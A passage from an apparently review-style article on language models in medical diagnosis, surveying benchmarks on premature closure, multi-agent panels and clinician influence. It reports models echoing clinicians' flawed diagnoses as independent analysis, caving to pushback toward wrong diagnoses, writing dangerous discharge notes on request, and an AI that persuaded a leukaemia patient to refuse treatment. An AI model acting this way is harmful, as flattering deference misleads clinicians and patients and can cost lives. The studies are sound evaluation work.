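The formula also leaves out the harm from choosing the wrong model. If a hospital has one model for hearts and another for lungs, somebody has to decide which one to use for a breathless patient, which is the "Geography is destiny" problem again. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* offers a more workable proposal, in which general language models, specialist models and clinicians work together. A general model could then keep the whole list of diseases under consideration while a specialist program reads the scan.

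The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model it is based on, since the two are roughly the same size. *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, compared recent medical models with their general counterparts and found gains on most of its health datasets. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found gains in *H-DDx*, one of the few comparisons to score a differential. They asked 22 models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 synthetic cases, without extended reasoning.

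They scored the lists in two ways. One was whether the list contained the correct disease. The other was a hierarchical score based on ICD-10, the successor to ICD-9. For every disease on the model's list and on the expected list, the researchers added the broader groups it belongs to, up to its chapter. Then they calculated:

Precision = entries on both lists ÷ entries on the model's list

Recall = entries on both lists ÷ entries on the expected list

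Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model therefore gets partial credit for a related disease.

| Model | Lists containing the correct disease | Hierarchical score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.5% | 0.319 |
| MediPhi (medical version of Phi) | 66.6% | 0.353 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.6% | 0.323 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical version of Gemma 3) | 76.5% | 0.331 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 0.367 |

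Both medical models beat their general-purpose counterparts on both measures. MediPhi ranked 20th of the 22 models on the first measure but second on the hierarchical one, which Lim and colleagues interpret as a hidden strength of specialised models. They suggest that medical training teaches broad categories well and rare diseases less well.

That is a mixed recommendation for a doctor at risk of premature closure. One patient had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. MediPhi's list omitted bronchiectasis but scored 0.57 because it included several other expected diseases, such as bronchitis and tuberculosis. GPT-4o's list included bronchiectasis but scored 0.21. A doctor who has already thought of bronchitis would learn more from GPT-4o's list.

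Other comparisons are less favourable to medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical appraisal of research articles, found a significant difference in only one of its pairs of medical and general models. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The general model was slightly better at choosing the definition of a medical term (76.1% against 74.1%, which could be chance) and clearly better at judging whether a word in a patient's record was jargon (58.8% against 53.1%).

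Of the 368 jargon-test items that UltraMedical got wrong and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary words that UltraMedical had classified as technical. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun found that largely the same internal parts carried knowledge of jargon in both models, but that a few parts favouring the answer "jargon" had more weight in UltraMedical. This bias is a little like a specialist's tendency to find the diseases of their own field everywhere, though misclassifying a word is very different from misdiagnosing a disease.

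Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer questions without removing its medical knowledge. II-Medical-8B, a model examined by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, gave the same answer letter for about 98% of discharge summaries and was right only 6% of the time. Its internal numbers still separated the chapters very well. A poor score on a multiple-choice test therefore does not always mean that a model lacks medical knowledge.

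Medical models also tend to do worse than the leading general ones. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), where models questioned a simulated patient for 12 turns before giving a diagnosis, general models such as GPT-4o did better than UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT in most specialties. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) used 4,844 questions from real meetings at which specialists discuss cancer patients. Medical models were no better than general models at answering in the specialist's place. The best medical model, Meditron3-70B, only matched Ministral 3 14B, a general model about a fifth of its size. These comparisons help a hospital choose a product, but they don't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models also differ in size, age and design.

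Medical training therefore seems to help modestly when it is recent and well done, but using a newer general model can easily help more. These results don't show whether AI inherits organ-specific framing, because the models were trained on medicine as a whole, not on cardiology alone.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether training on one specialty narrows a model's differential. The pieces for one exist. Researchers could take a single general model and fine-tune copies of it on equal numbers of real records from a heart clinic, a lung clinic and a neurology clinic, plus one copy on a mixture of all three. Each copy would then list possible diagnoses for the same patients, described as they were on arrival. The cases should be ambiguous, and the correct disease should lie outside the training specialty about half of the time. Two numbers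 would matter most:

Narrowing = share of the list from the training specialty − the same share for the mixed copy

Extra misses = rate at which the list omits a correct disease from another specialty − the same rate for the mixed copy

The second number would be needed to show whether the specialty had pushed the correct disease off the list, because the first alone would not show harm, just as it did not for the specialists in Hashem and colleagues' experiment.

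Doctors would have to label each diagnosis by organ, because the ICD chapters do not consistently group diseases that way. Pneumonia is in the respiratory chapter, but tuberculosis is among the infections, lung cancer among the tumours and pulmonary embolism in the circulatory chapter. A list of diagnoses confined to the lungs could therefore span four chapters and look broad.

The researchers could also repeat the experiment with specialist roles instead of fine-tuning, to see which has the larger effect. In another version, they could add the diagnoses that the heart clinic's doctors missed and colleagues found later to the clinic's records before training. If the missing diseases then returned to the model's lists, the fault would lie in the clinic's records, and the kind of feedback Scott and Campbell recommend for doctors would help the model too.

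## Tests of whether language models commit too early

A model that knows the diseases of every organ system can still settle on a diagnosis too soon. Most of the tests described so far would not detect this, because they give the model the whole case at once and require an answer. Researchers have therefore tried revealing a case in stages, removing the right answer from the answer choices, and making the model decide what to ask and when to stop. The results conflict, partly because researchers define "committing too early" differently.

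### Cases revealed in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. The newest models, from 2025, included GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. For each vignette, the model answered questions about possible diagnoses, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, and received more information along the way. It chose its answers from lists in which several options could be right.

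*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, says that every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed to produce an adequate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper reports only that failure rates on differentials "often" exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too early, whereas clinicians keep other possibilities open.

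Much of the 80% failure rate is due to the scoring. A medical student matched each free-text answer to the listed options, and the answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. The failure rate therefore counts both leaving out a disease, which may be a sign of premature closure, and adding an extra one, which is closer to the opposite. Long lists are also hard to get completely right. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 20% of the time.

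Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy measure that seems to give partial credit. On that measure, models scored about 8 percentage points lower on differentials than on questions about tests, and about 21 points lower than on final diagnoses. Differentials were still the weakest area, but by a much smaller margin than the contrast between 90% and 80% suggests.

The researchers turned off web search, and also extended reasoning where a model had a setting for it, so their results are a baseline rather than the best these models could do. No doctors answered the same questions. The models also received the next batch of information even after a poor differential, so an early mistake did not limit the information they got later, as it usually would.

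To summarize performance, Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in the five types of question as a five-sided shape and compared its area with that of a perfect score. For accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the plot, this works out as:

Score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

The score is roughly accuracy squared, so a model with 80% accuracy throughout scores 0.64 and one with 90% scores 0.81. This widens the gaps between models but ranks them almost exactly as plain accuracy does (rank correlation 0.98), so the score adds little evidence that the models' reasoning is unbalanced.

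### Questions whose right answer is missing

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure more broadly, as giving an answer or advice when it would be safer to ask for more information, decline, or send the patient for care. They tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026.

In one test, researchers gave language models 990 multiple-choice questions, about half from American licensing exams and half from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. The models still chose an answer on 53% to 82% of the altered questions.

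Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 health conversations and 191 adversarial requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. On average, the models responded inappropriately to 30% of the conversations and 78% of the adversarial requests. The researchers then repeated all the tests with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, they told the models to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the rest, they told the models to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty instead of speculating.

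| Inappropriate answers, without → with safety prompt | Answer removed (US questions) | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

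The safety prompt helped every model on every task, but all five still gave inappropriate answers to most of the adversarial requests. Grok 3 improved most on the altered exam questions, but it also became less accurate on the intact ones, where the other four models lost only about one percentage point.

Some of this behavior may not be premature closure in the clinical sense. In one conversation that Handler and colleagues present as an example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 responded with a detailed list of possible causes, some interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes only briefly and concentrated on when to seek care, and its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75. But Grok 3's first answer had already listed many possible causes. It failed to ask the patient any questions, which matters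 but is a different fault from premature closure. The first answer would also have been more useful than the second if a doctor had asked the question.

Conversations that lacked context but showed no sign of danger contribute heavily to the 30%. In these, the judges counted any direct answer without a request for clarification as premature closure. The models gave such answers in an average of 81% of these 181 conversations, and these answers make up more than half of all the closures in the 861. The average was 19% where the missing context could have concealed an emergency. The models were also told in the ordinary prompt to give a "clear, direct" response, so they were partly following instructions. But the 30% could also be too low, because 250 of the conversations contained enough information to answer and could not count as closure. Without them, the average is about 42%.

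Some of the adversarial requests seem to test obedience. One described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes wrote these dangerous notes while correctly naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

The altered exam questions come closer to the clinical problem because the correct disease is missing from the options, as it often is from a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. A model that picks the least bad option resembles a doctor who shifts confidence among the wrong diseases. But the examiners, not the model, supplied the options, and "choose the best answer" can reasonably mean the best one available. Handler and colleagues did not test how often doctors would abstain.

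GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, also judged the conversations and adversarial requests for the main results. Claude Opus 4.7, another of the five, judged them too, and the two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.69). GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on the health conversations, but this result still deserves some caution because the model was judging its own responses.

### When the model chooses what to ask

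Al Essa and colleagues had to infer premature closure from how fast students read. When a model has to request each piece of information, researchers can instead count the requests it makes before it stops.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models, the newest from early 2026, on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, covering a first outpatient visit, a week on the ward and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round the model could request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy, and decided when to stop and commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall.

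The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several stopped after one or two requests and never obtained the genetic results that should have determined treatment. Stopping an investigation too soon is one form of premature closure. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69), although this may be because better models both request more information and reason better. Specialists wouldn't order every test either, and none worked through the cases for comparison.

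Braitsch and colleagues tested whether models revised their diagnoses by comparing those from the first and last rounds with the correct answer for each round. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, only 111 (34%) had become fully correct by the last round. Of 307 that were correct at first, 156 (51%) were no longer correct by the last round. The researchers interpret the persistence of early errors as anchoring.

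These figures overstate how often the models stuck with a mistaken diagnosis, because a partly correct diagnosis counted as wrong and the correct answer became more detailed in later rounds. In one case, models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia, then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia. Most were still scored as having got worse because they left out the exact subtype and risk group. Across all cases, completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last. The models more often failed to refine a diagnosis than to abandon a mistaken one. This is still a serious failing in blood cancer, because the subtype determines the treatment.

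A doctor who read the models' written reasoning would probably not notice that a model had stopped too early. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge, found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 written records from 17 models. The most common were premature closure, anchoring and ending the search after one plausible explanation. The count excluded incomplete investigations and missed findings, which the researchers measured separately, so it probably understates the problem. On R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, 91% of the records reached the threshold for high quality. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that R-IDEA measures how well reasoning is written down, not whether it produced the answer.

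Models may also become surer of a diagnosis simply by keeping it. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models simulated oral exams, with more information arriving between stages. All the models tended to grow more confident in the diagnoses they kept, right or wrong. The researchers call this a form of confirmation bias, but a model that weighed the evidence without bias could also grow more confident in a wrong diagnosis if the right disease was never on its list.

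### How far new information moves a model

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess how students revise their opinions. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or decision, and then a new fact. The student rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). There is no single right answer. Under the usual scoring, the credit depends on a panel of experts:

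Credit = experts who gave that rating ÷ experts who gave the most common rating

If ten experts on a panel chose +1 and five chose +2, a student would get full credit for +1 and half credit for +2. An expert who disagreed with the majority would also lose credit, so a score of 68% doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such questions to ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published results, reports that OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The comparison group was 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The better models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

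The models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. This is almost the reverse of anchoring, since they revised their assessments too much. Reasoning training did not reliably help. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, the reasoning model o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o.

In MedEinst, by contrast, models often kept the old diagnosis after researchers replaced the findings that supported it. The format may explain the difference. A script concordance question asks about the effect of one fact, which implies that the fact matters, whereas in MedEinst the model has to notice the decisive finding among many others. Script concordance questions also supply the diagnosis, so they test how much weight a model gives a fact but not whether it will give up a diagnosis it has already made itself.

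### Real emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the view that models do badly at the uncertain start of a case. The study used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital at three points: the nurse's triage, the emergency doctor's assessment and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point. Two other physicians then rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

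| Lists containing the exact diagnosis or one very close to it | Triage | Emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67% | 72% | 82% |
| Physician 1 | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Physician 2 | 50% | 53% | 70% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. Its advantage was largest when there was least information. Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest on the initial differential, and o1's accuracy was likewise lowest at triage, but doctors also find triage harder. The scoring differs too. A list here needed only one diagnosis close to the right one, and wrong suggestions were not penalized, so several of the lists that failed Rao and colleagues' test might have passed this one.

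This kind of scoring is arguably more relevant to a doctor at risk of premature closure, since one good suggestion is enough to reopen a case. But the experiment did not measure whether o1 kept its early diagnoses too long. Brodeur and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, also reports that the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning, so other people had already framed the case. The model and the two physicians received the same framing, which makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether o1 reached a diagnosis independently or would have rejected a wrong label.

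The physicians in the comparison were internists, not emergency doctors, and all the patients were ill enough to be admitted. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says that the researchers did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong. In a separate set of 18 teaching cases, o1's preview version included a median of 92% of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, but it did not do significantly better than the doctors.

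### Panels that challenge the first diagnosis

Teams of doctors sometimes ask one member to argue against the favoured diagnosis. Developers can imitate this by prompting one model to play several roles, or by having several copies of it debate.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAI-DxO, built at Microsoft. One role on its panel keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities. Another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. The remaining two watch costs and check for mistakes. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

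The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system, or a doctor, then had to ask for everything else from another language model that held the case file, and each diagnostic test had a price.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
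| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. The 21 doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain. They could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources, partly because the answers were online. In practice they would look things up, ask colleagues and refer many of these patients to specialists. The doctors also worked on only the 56 newest cases, although the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the full set. The 20% therefore measures how well generalists do alone and from memory on cases that the journal chose for their difficulty.

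The comparison between o3 and the panel is more informative about premature closure. When Nori and colleagues read cases where the two disagreed, o3 often seemed to stick to its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its own. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixated on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, and a question about hand sanitizer led it to the right diagnosis for $795.

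In that case, the role that kept the list of hypotheses, not the challenger, raised the possibility of poisoning. All five versions of MAI-DxO that Nori and colleagues compared include the challenger, so its contribution is unknown. The panel without a budget improved o3's accuracy by only 3 points, which could be due to chance, though it cut costs by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Weaker models working alone tended to consider fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. This is much like premature closure in doctors, and o3 seems to have had less of it for the panel to correct.

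All the patients in these cases were seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a minor complaint. That error is a real risk for a system that keeps looking for alternatives.

An earlier experiment produced a much larger improvement. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 cases that doctors had misdiagnosed, apparently because of cognitive biases. One was the woman with tuberculosis whom doctors had treated for heart failure. GPT-4 Turbo played four roles: a junior resident who proposed a diagnosis, a second resident who argued against it, a senior doctor who looked for biases, and a recorder who summarized the discussion. The researchers ran each case five times. None of the 80 initial diagnoses was correct,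 but after the discussion the panel's answer included the right disease in 61 of the 80 runs (76%).

The initial accuracy of 0% is largely a product of the design. Ke and colleagues prompted the first resident to make "swift assumptions", so they were correcting a fault they had introduced. The initial answer was also a single diagnosis, while the final one could include two. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4 Turbo without the instruction to be hasty, asked directly for its two most likely diagnoses. Three doctors who read the same cases were right 27% of the time with their first choice and 48% when their two alternatives also counted.

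Like Graber and colleagues' collection of errors, the sample contained only cases in which the first diagnosis had been wrong, so even a panel member that objected to every diagnosis would have seemed useful. Nobody tested how often the panel would have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Fifteen of the cases had already been published, so GPT-4 Turbo may have learned some of the answers in training.

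Explicit discussion of biases may have helped a little. When a subject expert replaced the senior doctor who looked for biases, the panel was right in 69% of runs, and with neither role it was right in 64%. With only 16 distinct cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from having a second role argue against the first, or from giving the model another attempt.

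### Differences between tasks and model generations

The same model can do well on one test of committing too early and badly on another. Of Handler and colleagues' five models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an answer when the correct one was missing, but the least likely to go along with an adversarial request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at noticing that the correct answer was missing, but a preview version of it scored well below GPT-4o on script concordance. A hospital can't assume that a model that abstains well on exam questions will also keep investigating when it should.

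Some results depend more on the model's release date than others. In Rao and colleagues' test, newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, and models designed for reasoning did better overall. In Braitsch and colleagues' test, models released later also tended to score higher (correlation 0.51). Ke and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo and McCoy and colleagues' for o3 and GPT-4o are therefore poor guides to current models, at least for accuracy.

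Models' ability to recognize when not to answer may improve more slowly than their medical knowledge. The two newest models in Handler and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose an answer on 64% and 81% of the altered American exam questions, and the three older ones did so on 55% to 78%. Five models from five companies are too few to establish a trend. But a model can learn much more medicine and still answer whenever asked, particularly if its training rewarded helpful answers more than admissions of uncertainty. Handler and colleagues think that prompts alone won't fix this and that developers will need to reward models for abstaining when they should.

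## When the clinician or patient tells the model what they believe

Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind by the time they consult a language model, and they may type it in with the case. If the model's answer includes the same diagnosis, it looks like a second opinion but may only repeat the doctor's own. Patients run the same risk when they ask a model about a disease they have read about.

Sycophancy, the best-known form of this problem, is fairly easy to notice because the user objects and the model visibly gives way. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe a less visible form, which they call silent echoing. The model repeats the doctor's diagnoses and proposed tests in its own list and presents the list as independent analysis, without showing the doctor where those items came from.

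### When a doctor shares a list of diagnoses

Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, each cut off before the experts' discussion. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024 and the rest from 2025. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's reasoning attached and 20 times with misleading reasoning attached. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

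The expert's reasoning listed possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps. To make the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis without replacing it and swapped the next steps for poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. This imitates a doctor who has settled on a reasonable but incomplete list, which is close to premature closure, though the misleading version did not argue for a wrong disease at this stage.

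After the misleading reasoning, the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations, but its size varied greatly:

| Configuration | Change after misleading reasoning, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
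| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

In the affected runs, a model left out a disease it would otherwise have listed, apparently because the doctor's list didn't include it. The researchers asked for only three to seven diagnoses, so the doctor's suggestions may have replaced the model's own.

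Models given an expert's reasoning included the correct diagnosis more often in every configuration, by an average of 20.4 points. Copying could account for much of this gain, since the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list. Copying was clearly common, as the share of runs that had at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% in a typical configuration. But models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often in every configuration, which copying alone wouldn't produce unless the order of the expert's list revealed the answer. Some of the gain therefore probably came from better reasoning, though the experiment can't show how much.

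The 20.4 points help a doctor less than they seem to, because a doctor whose list already includes the right disease learns little when the model lists it too. The model is most useful when the doctor has missed the disease, but in those cases sharing the list made most models less likely to mention it.

The echoing doesn't depend on carefully edited lists. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists that real clinicians had written for six other cases, the share of runs in which it gave at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

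### Harmful recommendations and two remedies

The misleading reasoning also included 246 next steps that clinicians rated potentially harmful, on a World Health Organization scale that runs from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the 27 potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. With only 27 steps, each one changes the percentage by almost 4 points.

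Models would have suggested some of the steps they repeated even without seeing the clinician's reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro at the same setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but seeing the reasoning raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by at most half a percentage point, so it would probably have suggested many of them anyway.

One remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. These are the averages across all 21 configurations:

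| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter removes a lot of harmful advice, but the table overstates its benefit. A doctor normally runs a model once, not 20 times, and so would see less harmful advice than the middle column shows. Suppose one bad recommendation appears in 10% of runs and another in 60%. The filter would cut the share of doctors who see the first from 10% to zero, but raise the share who see the second from 60% to nearly 100%. Filtering therefore works well against occasional errors but exposes more doctors to consistent ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal recommendations in more than half of their runs, so the filter would leave those in place. It also discarded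 about a fifth of the expert's helpful recommendations.

The other remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tried this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see) described the user as an inexperienced clinician. In another, the clinician began their message by admitting low confidence, and a third version did both. Before these changes, misleading reasoning had reduced how often GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three versions eliminated that drop, and they largely or entirely removed the smaller losses in the other two models.

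None of the versions reduced the benefit of expert reasoning. This is encouraging because a model that discounted everything an unsure clinician wrote would have lost that benefit. Their effect on harmful advice was less consistent. Averaged across the three models, the share of mildly and moderately harmful steps that a model repeated at least once fell from about 53% to about 20%, but the share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. One version raised GPT-5's repetition of potentially fatal steps from 40.7% to 51.9%.

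A doctor who has closed too early is unlikely to volunteer any doubts, so the software would have to add the warning itself.

### Winning an argument with a model

A doctor may also argue with a model after seeing its answer. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to pick one diagnosis from its list, in runs where the list included the correct one. If the model picked wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it picked correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The researchers then measured two rates:

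Corrigibility = runs where the model moved to the correct diagnosis ÷ runs where it started with a wrong one

Susceptibility = runs where the model moved to the wrong diagnosis ÷ runs where it started with the correct one

An ideal assistant would have high corrigibility and low susceptibility, and none of these models came close:

| Configuration | Corrigibility | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
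| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about a diagnosis, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's diagnosis, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the doctor is right at 100 to 97, a probability of 51%. GPT-4o would almost certainly have switched whether the doctor was right or wrong, so its agreement is almost no evidence. The same calculation gives 65% for GPT-5 without reasoning and about 80% with it. But if GPT-5 with reasoning doesn't switch, the probability that the doctor is right falls only from 50% to about 44%, because it rejects most correct arguments too. These figures are rough, since the cases a model first got wrong were probably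 harder than the ones it got right.

Llama 3.3 70B switched to almost any diagnosis the clinician proposed, while the other configurations all switched less often when the proposed diagnosis was implausible. Giving reasons for the proposed diagnosis had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician explained the alternative and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of runs with an explanation and 73.9% without one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explained argument more critically and treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, but they didn't test this.

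### Hints that name a specialty

A doctor's suggestion can also name a field of medicine rather than a disease, as a referral does. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested such suggestions on a team of AI agents in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. GPT-4.1 (2025) played a doctor, a patient, a specialist and a source of test results. The doctor agent questioned the patient for ten turns and could then consult the specialist for up to five turns.

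Another copy of GPT-4.1 played a human onlooker, who told the doctor agent to consider a specialty, either right or wrong, and a group of conditions within it. For example, it suggested dermatology and skin cysts for a patient with a swelling on the neck. The onlooker gave these hints at "fault points", the turns where the doctor agent's leading diagnosis changed most in runs without hints.

In the main comparison, the doctor agent was right in 50% of cases without a hint, 56% with a correct hint and 60% when the correct hint came with reasons. With a wrong hint, it was right in 48%. That is about one case fewer than with no hint, out of about 50, so it is almost no evidence of harm. In a set of 25 cases where Liu and colleagues gave hints during both the patient and specialist conversations, wrong hints lowered accuracy from 60% to 40%, which is a larger drop but still only five cases.

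The largest reported benefit from a correct hint, up to 40 points, seems to rest on a baseline of 19%. The table that gives this baseline describes 25 cases, but 19% is impossible with 25 cases, since four correct answers would be 16% and five would be 20%. A correct hint also gives away part of the answer, so some improvement is unsurprising.

Wrong hints also led to more requests for tests and more disagreement between the doctor and specialist agents. Correct hints made the doctor agent finish earlier, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Similarly, the interns in Staal and colleagues' study wrote shorter lists when given any suggested diagnosis. A hint that improves accuracy can therefore still make premature closure more likely.

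### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Patients can be even more committed to a diagnosis than doctors. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) begins with Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose story appeared in the *New York Times*. An AI convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late and died of the cancer.

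To measure this tendency, the researchers rewrote 1,391 exam questions and published case reports in the first person. Nine models, all with reasoning turned off, each read a case and listed their five leading diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then objected three times without adding any symptom or test result, so new clinical evidence couldn't explain any change in the list. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were then the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants.

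The patient insisted on one of four wrong explanations: a disease close to the correct one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The patient also had one of four personas. One was anxious after reading health forums, one found the model's diagnosis too upsetting to accept, one reported that other AI systems disagreed, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years.

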